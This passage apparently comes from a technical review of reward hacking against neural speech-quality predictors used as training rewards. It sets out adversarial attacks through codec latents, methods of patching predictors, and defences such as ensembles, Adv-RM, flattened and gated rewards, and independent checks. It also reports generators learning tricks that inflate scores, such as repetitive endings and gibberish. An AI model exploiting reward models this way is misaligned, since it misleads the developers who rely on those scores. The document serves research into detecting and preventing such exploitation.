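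A panel is much cheaper than a listening test, but it only approximates one. Two of the four measures in Alavi and Williamson's panel depend on neural networks, which may have faults of their own. The rule also excludes some reward inflation, so hackability can understate how much undeserved reward a generator could get. For example, a perturbation that raises the score by a full point without changing any of the panel measures doesn't count as a hack.

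The clips that counted as hacks were hardly damaged. The hacks against SSL-MOS lowered ESTOI by 0.023 and SI-SDR by 1.03 dB, just past the margins. Scores from UTMOS and DNSMOS, which were not used in that attack, fell by only 0.004 and 0.048 points. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so people might not hear any difference.

### Separating the attack from the codec

A codec alters speech slightly even when the latent is unperturbed, and some predictors score the result higher or lower than the original. Comparing the attacked clip with the original would therefore mix the codec's effect on the score with the attack's, so both conditions use the codec's unperturbed output as the baseline.

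The difference was largest for a version of SSL-MOS that Alavi and Williamson had retrained to resist several kinds of attack. On average, this version scored speech 0.95 points higher after the codec had processed it. Suppose it gives an original clip 3.00, the codec's unperturbed output 3.95 and the attacked version 4.05. The attacked version scores 1.05 points above the original, more than three times the threshold, but only 0.10 above the codec's output, so the attack fails if that output is the baseline.

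This predictor's hackability was 31 per cent with the original as the baseline for the score, which made the retraining seem to have failed badly, but 8 per cent with the codec's output as the baseline, among the lowest of all the retrained versions. The 31 per cent figure would probably have been higher if a hack did not also have to make a panel measure worse.

The average shift doesn't always show whether the correction will raise or lower a predictor's rate. NISQA's rate rose from 84 to 90 per cent after the correction, although the codec raises its scores by 0.14 points on average, which should have made it look less hackable. This is probably because the shift varies between clips. Where the codec lowers a clip's score a lot, an attack can add more than 0.3 points and still leave the score below the original.

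Alavi and Williamson introduced the correction after running the experiments and recalculated every figure from stored outputs. Changing a measure after seeing the results is usually somewhat suspect, but this change counted against them, because one of their preregistered hypotheses passed under the old baseline and failed under the new one.

### Why one attacker is not enough

A low hack rate can mean that the predictor is robust or that the attacker learned badly. To see how much depends on luck, Alavi and Williamson trained five attackers against one fixed predictor, changing only the random seed. The least successful attacker never hacked it, which on its own would have made the predictor look immune, but the most successful hacked it on 38 per cent of clips.

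They recommend reporting the highest success rate that any of several attackers reaches. This makes sense because a generator needs only one way of fooling its reward model. The highest rate among five attackers is still only a lower limit on how often the predictor can be fooled, since a sixth might do better. The highest rate also tends to rise with the number of attackers, so two predictors can be compared only if both were tested against the same number.

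### Four predictors under the same attack

Each predictor faced five attackers. The gain is the average rise in score above the codec's unperturbed output:

| Predictor | Average hackability | Highest of five attackers | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 90% | 92% | +0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 21% | 25% | +0.19 |
| DNSMOS overall | 14% | 20% | +0.12 |
| UTMOS | 6% | 8% | +0.14 |

NISQA is the easiest predictor to fool. Even the least successful attacker against it reached 88 per cent, far above the best result against any other predictor. This matters in practice because developers use NISQA as a reward.

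The ranking of the other three predictors is less certain. Another set of five attackers against SSL-MOS had rates from 0 to 26 per cent, which includes all the averages for DNSMOS and UTMOS. UTMOS had a slightly larger average gain than DNSMOS but less than half its hackability, so more of the gains against DNSMOS must have passed both tests. A different threshold might bring the hackability of the two closer together or reverse their order.

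The choice of test clips may also have influenced the ranking. The clips came from BVCC, which was also used to train SSL-MOS and UTMOS, whereas NISQA was trained mainly on telephone and internet calls. NISQA might be harder to fool on a degraded phone call. But similarity between training and test clips can't fully explain the ranking, because DNSMOS was trained on the output of noise suppressors and still did better than SSL-MOS.

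### Why UTMOS did well here and badly elsewhere

UTMOS has the best result in this comparison, but Huang and Toda easily found badly damaged speech that kept a high UTMOS score. The two attacks differ in strength, direction and access to the predictor.

Huang and Toda used UTMOS's gradients and set no limit on the size of the change, whereas Alavi and Williamson's attacker had access only to scores and had to keep changes to a fixed size. Huang and Toda also tried to keep a high score steady rather than raise it. A predictor whose scores stay high when audio is damaged can therefore fail Huang and Toda's test and still pass Alavi and Williamson's.

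But one of Alavi and Williamson's own results suggests that UTMOS is also vulnerable to attacks that raise its score. They attacked SSL-MOS with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps while keeping the change to each audio sample within 0.002. The perturbations also raised the clips' UTMOS score by 0.80 points, although the attack hadn't used UTMOS.

This result differs from those of the attacks by the MERL team and by Ochiai and colleagues, which barely changed the scores of predictors they did not target. SSL-MOS and UTMOS are more closely related than the predictors in those experiments. Both start from wav2vec 2.0 and learn from BVCC ratings, so they may have learned some of the same errors. The result fits Ilyas and colleagues' theory that attacks transfer between networks that rely on the same features, but it could also come from shared quirks of wav2vec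 2.0.

The 6 per cent figure for UTMOS is therefore most relevant to a developer whose training procedure uses only the predictor's scores and has coarse control over the audio. It is little reassurance to someone who trains with the predictor's gradients.

*Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* offers some support for preferring UTMOS to DNSMOS in score-only training. The paper describes training separate versions of an enhancement system on single rewards with a relative of GRPO. In a listening test, 21 people compared pairs of outputs, and their choices were converted into Elo ratings. The original system was rated 1,476, the version trained on UTMOS 1,494 and the version trained on DNSMOS 1,335. By these ratings, listeners would choose the original system over the DNSMOS version about 69 per cent of the time, while the UTMOS version and the original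 were almost level.

The paper suggests that UTMOS is harder to exploit because it learned from human ratings. DNSMOS also learned from human ratings, so that can't be the whole explanation. The test was also small, since each person judged only ten samples, giving about 210 choices across ten possible pairings. Using UTMOS as a reward had no clear harm or benefit.

### Patching a predictor with its own failures

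Alavi and Williamson trained an attacker to find clips that their own copy of SSL-MOS overrated, then retrained the predictor on those clips. They repeated this cycle, training a new attacker against each retrained predictor.

Each hack supplied a pair of clips, the codec's unperturbed output *c* and the attacked version *y*. Retraining combined the ordinary loss for predicting listeners' ratings with

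max( 0, 0.5 − ( *R*(*c*) − *R*(*y*) ) )

The loss is zero once the predictor scores the unperturbed clip *c* at least half a point above the attacked clip *y*. If *c* scores 3.2 and *y* scores 3.6, the loss is 0.9, and retraining raises *c*'s score relative to *y*'s. Later rounds kept the hacks from earlier rounds so that the predictor would not lose its resistance to them.

The preferred clip is *c* rather than the original because, if the original were used, only *y* would have been through the codec. The predictor could then reduce its loss by giving lower scores to clips with any trace of the codec, without learning anything about the perturbation. In a single trial, hackability after three rounds was 1 per cent with *c* as the preferred clip and 17 per cent with the original.

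Alavi and Williamson tested the patched predictors with newly trained attackers in EnCodec's latent and in that of another codec, DAC, as well as with the gradient attack on the waveform. They also measured how well the predictors ranked speech systems compared with listeners, both on BVCC and on twelve other test sets. The figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

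| Version of SSL-MOS | Hacked through EnCodec | Hacked through DAC | Hacked by gradient attack | Rank correlation on BVCC | Rank correlation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 23 ± 21% | 7 ± 11% | 99.9% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| One round | 5 ± 5% | 16 ± 3% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Two rounds | 2 ± 1% | 14 ± 3% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Three rounds | 14 ± 18% | 13 ± 3% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
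| Three rounds, all three kinds of attack | 8 ± 11% | 2 ± 3% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Random perturbations | 2 ± 2% | 20 ± 5% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Two rounds of patching seemed to work very well against the EnCodec attack, but a third undid much of the gain. Alavi and Williamson had committed to three rounds in advance, so they couldn't stop at the best result. Their first preregistered hypothesis failed because hackability did not fall in every run. After three rounds, it had fallen by 38 percentage points in one run but risen by 4 and 7 in the other two.

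An attacker from the first round never fooled the patched predictors when it was reused without retraining, but new attackers did. Lin, Tseng and Tsao did not test their repair of DNSMOS against new attackers.

The patches didn't protect the predictors against other attacks. Attacks through DAC hacked the patched predictors about twice as often as the unpatched one, although the unpatched figure varies so much between runs that the increase is uncertain. The gradient attack succeeded on virtually every clip with or without the patches.

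The rate for the gradient attack can't be compared with the rates for the two codecs, because this attack changes the waveform directly. Without a codec, the unperturbed baseline is the original clip, so the panel compares that clip with itself, which gives a perfect match. Almost any change will then make SI-SDR worse by more than 1 dB, so the rate in effect measures only how often the score rose by more than 0.3. It still shows that patching gave no useful protection against gradients.

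Retraining on all three kinds of attack gave the broadest protection but also caused the largest drop in correlation with listeners' ratings on the other test sets, from 0.73 to 0.55. The retrained predictor also scores speech 0.95 points higher after it passes through EnCodec. The corrected measure rightly excludes that shift from the attacker's success, but the shift could still matter in training. A text-to-speech system that always ends in EnCodec would receive the increase on every output, so training could not raise its score further by exploiting the shift. An enhancement network that can produce any waveform, however, might learn to imitate the codec's traces and raise its score by nearly a full point.

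### Random changes worked just as well

The last row of the table comes from a much simpler method. Alavi and Williamson added random perturbations of the same size to EnCodec's latent and trained the predictor to score the results below the unperturbed clips. The method needed no attacker, and no panel to decide what counted as a hack. Against the EnCodec attack, it worked at least as well as any number of rounds of patching, and it preserved more of the predictor's accuracy on unfamiliar speech than two or three rounds of patching.

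The comparison slightly favours the random method, which supplied about 20,000 pairs of clips while the attackers supplied 6,000 to 9,000, though all versions had the same number of training steps. A plausible explanation is that the predictor learns a general rule from both methods, that any disturbance of the latent should lower the score, and that random examples are enough for it to learn this. Pairs made by adding random white noise to the waveform did not have this effect, and hackability through EnCodec was 27 per cent when they were used.

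Such a rule may also explain why the predictors agreed less with listeners. Agreement fell most on TMHINT-QI, a collection of noisy speech. Alavi and Williamson suspect that a predictor trained to give perturbed audio lower scores does the same to recordings that are merely noisy. On BVCC, the patched predictors ranked systems as well as before, within a margin set in advance. But their errors on single clips grew, which a developer who checked only the system rankings would miss. The mean squared error rose from 0.234 to 0.272 after three rounds.

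### Training a generator against a patched predictor

Hackability would be of little use if it had no connection with what happens in training. To test the connection, Alavi and Williamson used three versions of SSL-MOS as rewards for the small enhancement network that can only turn 32 frequency bands up or down. They left out the usual KL penalty. The table shows how much each measure changed from its value before reward training, over three runs:

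| Measure | Unpatched reward | Reward after three rounds of patching | Reward patched with random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | +0.26 ± 0.01 | +0.27 ± 0.03 | +0.33 ± 0.05 |
| PESQ | −0.23 ± 0.17 | −0.03 ± 0.13 | +0.02 ± 0.05 |
| ESTOI | −0.057 ± 0.010 | −0.038 ± 0.013 | −0.043 ± 0.006 |
| SI-SDR | −6.1 ± 1.4 dB | −5.8 ± 1.4 dB | −5.7 ± 0.6 dB |
| DNSMOS | −0.08 ± 0.03 | −0.08 ± 0.06 | −0.08 ± 0.04 |
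| NISQA | +0.34 ± 0.19 | +0.30 ± 0.07 | +0.47 ± 0.06 |
| UTMOS | +0.02 ± 0.01 | +0.06 ± 0.03 | +0.08 ± 0.01 |

Alavi and Williamson conclude that patched predictors are safer rewards, mainly because PESQ hardly fell with the patched reward. Three runs are too few to establish this. If the runs are independent, the difference of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.12, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. PESQ is also an imperfect measure of quality, as de Oliveira and colleagues showed with their click, though the network here wasn't trained to raise PESQ.

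SI-SDR, by contrast, fell by about 6 dB under all three rewards, and patching did almost nothing to prevent it. After a drop of that size, the part of the output that doesn't match the clean speech has about four times as much power relative to the speech. Some of this may be a change of tone that listeners wouldn't mind much, since turning frequency bands up and down alters the whole waveform.

Another preregistered hypothesis, about how many measures would get worse, also failed. On average, 2.33 measures got worse with the unpatched reward and the same number with the patched one.

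The other quality predictors would not have revealed the problem. Under every reward, DNSMOS fell slightly while NISQA and UTMOS rose, so they could not be used to tell the runs in which PESQ dropped from those in which it held steady. Several predictors may overrate the same coarse change in tone, though some of the rise could be a real improvement, which only listeners could confirm.

Alavi and Williamson also used the patched predictor to score the networks' output. It gave 3.72 to the network before reward training, 2.77 to the network trained against the unpatched predictor, and 3.99 to the network trained against the patched one. The patched predictor may have detected the hack that fooled the unpatched one, but without a control for loudness, Alavi and Williamson can't tell whether the low score was a response to the hack or to degraded audio in general. In either case, the network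 trained against the patched predictor got the highest score, even though its SI-SDR had fallen nearly as far as that of the network trained against the unpatched one.

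## Other defences and what they cost

Retraining a predictor on its own failures is one way to stop a generator from getting undeserved rewards. Developers can also change the reward model in other ways, change the generator's objective, or check the finished speech with measures they did not use in training.

### Adversarial training and accuracy

The general form of adversarial training makes a network learn from the worst small change to each example. It looks for parameters *w* that

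minimise *E*[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ρ* of loss(*w*; *x* + *δ*) ]

where *ρ* is the largest change allowed. The inner maximum is an attack, and training has to run a new one for every example at every step. With a ten-step attack, training takes about eleven times as much computation.

Adversarial training can also make a predictor less accurate. Alavi and Williamson trained one version of SSL-MOS on clips from a gradient attack on the waveform. The attack still succeeded on 97 per cent of test clips, compared with 99.9 per cent before, while the predictor's rank correlation with listeners on unfamiliar test sets fell from 0.73 to 0.64. They used five attack steps in training and 50 in the test, so a stronger attack in training might have given more protection but reduced accuracy further. Lin and colleagues did not test their retrained DNSMOS against listeners' ratings, so it may have lost accuracy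 too.

### Retraining the predictor alongside the generator

Speech researchers ran into this problem before reward training became common. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained a network called Quality-Net to predict PESQ scores, froze it, and used its gradient to improve a speech enhancement system. As a precaution, they only let the enhancement system turn down parts of the noisy spectrogram, so it could not add sounds. They also limited Quality-Net's slope so that a small change in the spectrogram could not change the score much.

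Average PESQ rose from 2.47 to 2.57, and 15 listeners preferred the result to the earlier system's output. But following Quality-Net's gradient raised real PESQ for only the first few updates. After that, real PESQ fell while Quality-Net's score kept rising. Fu and his co-authors concluded that the enhancement system had fooled Quality-Net by producing speech unlike anything in its training data.

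Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, dealt with this by training the two networks in turn:

1. The generator processes a batch of noisy recordings.
2. The procedure calculates the real PESQ of each output.
3. The predictor learns to match these values.
4. The generator learns from the updated predictor, and the cycle starts again.

If the generator finds a sound that the predictor overrates, the next cycle trains the predictor on the correct score for that sound. With the same generator, this method reached a PESQ of 2.13, compared with 2.03 for an ordinary spectral loss, and listeners again preferred the result. *MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) later raised PESQ by a further 0.3, to 3.15, on another test set.

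The method works because a computer can calculate PESQ for every new output. A predictor of human ratings would need new ratings from listeners, who are too slow to supply them in every cycle. Collecting ratings less often would give the generator many updates in which to exploit an outdated predictor. The method also corrects only the differences between the predictor and PESQ, so PESQ's own faults remain, such as its high score for noisy speech that starts with a huge click.

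### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose four predictors score two clips, and the second clip fools one of them:

| Clip | Scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1, 3.2, 3.2, 3.3 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.13 |
| Fools one predictor | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 4.4 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 2.98 |

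The second clip still scores clearly higher on the mean and slightly higher on the median. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement, so the ordinary clip then scores higher. If the second clip fooled all four predictors equally, it would score higher under every rule.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models for text. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

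Ensembles of five reward models resisted reward hacking better than single models, and they worked best when each member came from a different pretraining run. Some faults remained because all members shared them. For example, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and chatbots overused formulaic answers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a mathematical version of this result. If the members' errors average out to zero, the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of members *n* grows. If the members share a bias, adding more of them only brings training closer to the biased average. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a language model a smoother reward than a single evaluator did, but late in training the reward still rose while the model's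 accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

For speech, an ensemble of UTMOS and SSL-MOS would be a poor choice because both start from wav2vec 2.0 and learn from the same ratings. A more varied ensemble may not be enough either. Ochiai and colleagues raised the scores of four different predictors with one perturbation, and listeners heard no improvement.

### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement between reward models to find errors in text rewards. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that one reward model likes and another dislikes. The attacking model's own reward is

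*R*₁ − *λ*·*R*₂ if *R*₁ is above the average for ordinary responses

*R*₁ − *C* otherwise

Here *R*₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and *R*₂ is the score from the second reward model. The constant *λ* is larger than 1, so a low *R*₂ counts for more than a high *R*₁, and *C* is large enough that the second case is always worse.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. In 79 to 100 per cent of cases, human judges found the resulting response worse than an ordinary one, although the reward model had scored it higher. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

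Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an adversarial one, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but the whole process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse.

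Adv-RM cannot find an error that both reward models share. Disagreement also had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05, compared with −0.70 for adversarial ones). An ensemble that always subtracts the standard deviation may therefore add noise to the reward for most outputs.

Alavi and Williamson modelled their patching of SSL-MOS on Adv-RM and found that random perturbations worked as well as adversarial ones. In text, Adv-RM gave more stable training than a method that used random responses to other prompts. The results may differ because Alavi and Williamson's random perturbations were the same size as the attack and altered the same codec latent, whereas a fluent answer to another question has little in common with adversarial gibberish.

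### Scoring the worst case nearby

A developer can also keep the reward model as it is and change how training uses it. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper on image generators, replace an output's score with the lowest score in its neighbourhood. The generator's parameters *θ* should then

maximise *E*[ min over ‖*δ*‖ < *ρ* of *R*( *G*(*θ*) + *δ* ) ]

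where *G*(*θ*) is the generated image. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so they move the image a distance *ρ* in the direction in which the score falls fastest. For a small *ρ*, the result is about

*R*(*x*) − *ρ* · ‖gradient of *R* at *x*‖

With *ρ* = 0.01, an output with a score of 4.0 and a gradient length of 80 gets a reward of 3.2. An output with a score of 3.6 and a gradient length of 10 gets 3.5, so training steers the generator towards the second output. Kim and Sim call this flattening the reward. They also applied a similar worst-case change to the generator's parameters, and found that the two methods work best together.

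The table shows their largest improvement, for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training used only the first score:

| Version | HPSv2.1 (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| Ordinary reward | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| Flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Training with the ordinary reward lowered PickScore, while training with the flattened one raised all three scores. With a stronger training method, flattening helped much less, raising PickScore only from 21.96 to 22.13. Seventeen annotators preferred the images from flattened rewards in 57 to 68 per cent of comparisons, but Kim and Sim consider this study too small to be conclusive.

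They tested only image generators, and nobody appears to have tried the full method on speech. The reward in *RRPO* comes closest, because it includes the emotion recogniser's loss after a small worst-case change to the embedding. But Wang and colleagues retrained the recogniser as well, so their results don't show what that term contributed.

Flattening a quality predictor's score might favour speech that already contains a little noise. Faint noise makes clean speech worse, so an accurate predictor's score should fall steeply around a clean recording, and a flattened reward would penalise that steepness. This risk should be smaller for rewards based on words or speaker identity, which faint noise rarely changes.

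### Combining different rewards

A combined reward adds scores for different qualities, so that a generator gains less from raising one at the expense of the others. *FlowSE-GRPO* tested this on a flow-matching system for speech enhancement. Besides DNSMOS, it used speaker similarity and SpeechBERTScore, both of which compare the output with the clean original. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation and added them with weights of 0.6 for DNSMOS and 1 for each of the others. The table gives results for test recordings without echo, with the last two scores as percentages:

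| Reward | DNSMOS | Speaker similarity | SpeechBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.373 | 88.88 | 86.35 |
| DNSMOS alone | about 3.59 | – | – |
| Speaker similarity alone | fell | about 91.2 | – |
| SpeechBERTScore alone | fell | – | about 87.2 |
| All three | 3.549 | 90.43 | 86.72 |

The paper calls the rise in DNSMOS to 3.59 "implausible" and concludes that the combined reward reduces reward hacking. But the combined reward kept about four-fifths of that gain, and the paper doesn't explain why 3.549 is believable if 3.59 is not. There was no listening test, so the evidence for less hacking comes from the other two scores, which training also optimised. On real noisy recordings, which have no clean original, the paper reports only DNSMOS.

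Setting the weights also took some trial and error. Too much weight on DNSMOS made training concentrate on that score, and too little hardly improved it.

In the listening test of *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, the system trained on DNSMOS, UTMOS and word accuracy together had the highest Elo rating, 1,571, compared with 1,476 for the original. Listeners chose it over the original 71 per cent of the time, but the test collected few choices. If those were split equally among the pairings, a margin that large would occur by chance about one time in 13. The system trained on word accuracy alone scored 1,541, so the two quality predictors may have added little.

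Using more rewards does not always improve results. Zuo, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGRPO for Vocal Separation*, trained a system to extract the singing from a piece of music. Before training, they examined how each of three hand-written rewards varied among outputs for the same song. One of them, ViSQOL, seemed to depend on features of the recording, such as silence at its ends and the balance between the stereo channels, so they corrected for this. Even with the corrected ViSQOL, the three rewards together gave slightly worse results than one reward alone on all five of their measures. When they also removed faulty recordings from the training data, the same three rewards did best on four of the five measures. With those recordings removed, the corrected ViSQOL led to better results than the original version on every measure. They tested the system on only 50 pieces and did not use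 listeners. Examining the rewards beforehand takes little compute, because it needs no reward training.

A combined reward also fails when one change raises several scores at once. The MERL team's perturbation simultaneously raised the scores from DNSMOS and two speaker networks.

### Setting the reward to zero

In a plain sum, a large gain in one score can pay for damage to another. A gated reward prevents this by giving nothing to an output that fails a minimum requirement. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* used one to train a system that acts out lines of drama:

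reward = style score + 15 − 10 · (character error rate), if the error rate is at most 0.2

reward = 0, otherwise

A large speech model receives the generated clip and then predicts an actor's real recording of the same line. The style score is the average log-probability the model assigns to the real recording's tokens, which is higher when the two styles match.

The researchers also trained versions without each part of the reward. Forty-eight listeners rated how well the style suited the role, on a scale from 0.5 to 5:

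| Training | Character error rate | Style score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.3% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| Full reward | 1.1% | −4.636 | 3.58 |
| Style score only | 61.1% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| Error rate only | 0.8% | −4.752 | 2.33 |

When trained on the style score alone, the generator learned to end its lines with repetitive sounds, which gave it the best style score and by far the worst rating. The full reward prevented this, but the experiment doesn't separate the gate's effect from that of the ordinary penalty for errors. That penalty was already strong, since one percentage point of character errors lowers the reward by 0.1 points, slightly more than the 0.09 points that training with the full reward added to the style score.

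A gate catches only the faults it measures, so one based on recognition errors may miss a click between two words. The listeners in this test might not have reported the click either, because they had instructions to ignore differences in audio quality. The recognisers that supplied the reward and the reported error rates also came from the same Step-Audio family, so the reported rates may be too low. Gates can also slow learning, because if every output in a GRPO group exceeds the limit, all of them get zero reward and the generator learns nothing from that group.

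### Checks from a different family

None of these defences is reliable enough to go unchecked, and a check is informative only if it doesn't share the reward's errors. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, measured how much this matters for speech recognisers. They generated three readings of each of 1,127 test sentences with F5-TTS and used a recogniser to choose the reading whose transcript best matched the text. They then used other recognisers to count the errors in the chosen readings.

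According to Whisper, a perfect choice would have cut the word error rate from 2.04 to 1.42 per cent. The table shows how much of the possible reduction each choice achieved. Distil-Whisper is a compressed version of Whisper:

| Recogniser that chose | Judged by Whisper | Judged by wav2vec 2.0 | Judged by HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil-Whisper, large | 26.0% | 18.2% | 27.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.9% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
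| Distil-Whisper, small | 0.0% | 6.8% | 22.6% |

Whisper rated the large Distil-Whisper's choices more than three times as highly as wav2vec 2.0's, while a larger wav2vec 2.0 model rated wav2vec 2.0's choices higher. HuBERT, which belongs to neither family, rated the two sets equally. Whisper's ratings gave the small Distil-Whisper no such advantage, so evaluating with a model from the same family doesn't always inflate the result.

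Yu and Kang recommend reporting error rates from at least two unrelated families. They also used two families together to choose the reading with the best average rank or the best worst-case rank. With ten readings per sentence, both methods cut the average error rate across the three judges from 1.83 to 1.61 per cent. Choosing with the large Distil-Whisper alone gave the same average, but the gains were less even across the judges. No people transcribed the speech, so it is unclear which judge was closest to the truth.

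Quality predictors need the same care. Even an unrelated predictor can miss a problem, as NISQA did when Alavi and Williamson trained an enhancement network on SSL-MOS. Huang and Toda's attacks on UTMOS showed that a steady score doesn't prove safety either. A check also loses its independence if developers use it to choose which version of a generator to keep, because they are then selecting for its errors.

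### Asking listeners

A blind listening test avoids errors that neural networks share, but a small one can miss both slight and rare faults. If one output in 50 contains a click, a test with 50 clips has about a 36 per cent chance of including no clicks. Listeners asked to rate only emotion or style may also ignore a hiss, and those asked to rate naturalness may not notice a wrong word. Automatic measures can cover thousands of clips, so they are useful for finding suspicious outputs for people to listen to.

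### When a reward rises by 0.3 points

Suppose a developer trains a text-to-speech system using UTMOS as the reward, and its average score on new sentences rises from 3.9 to 4.2. The increase could come from better speech or from reward hacking.

The developer first scores the old and new systems with a predictor and a recogniser that training did not use, both from unrelated families. If the new system does worse on either, something is probably wrong. If it does better on both, the gain is more believable but still unproven. The developer also listens to the clips whose UTMOS scores rose most, where a learned trick is likely to be most obvious.

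Next comes a blind test. Both systems read the same 50 sentences, and four listeners rate each clip, which gives 200 ratings per system. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point and are roughly independent, the difference between the two averages has a 95 per cent margin of about 0.2:

| Change in listeners' rating | Interpretation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 ± 0.2 | The speech improved, though perhaps by less than UTMOS indicates | Keep the new system |
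| 0.0 ± 0.2 | A gain of 0.3 is unlikely, so at least part of the rise is inflation | Keep the old system, and stop comparing the two by UTMOS |
| −0.3 ± 0.2 | The speech got worse | Reject the new system and look for the fault |

A result of +0.15 ± 0.2 would fit both no improvement and the full 0.3-point improvement. The developer would then need about 800 ratings per system to halve the margin of error.
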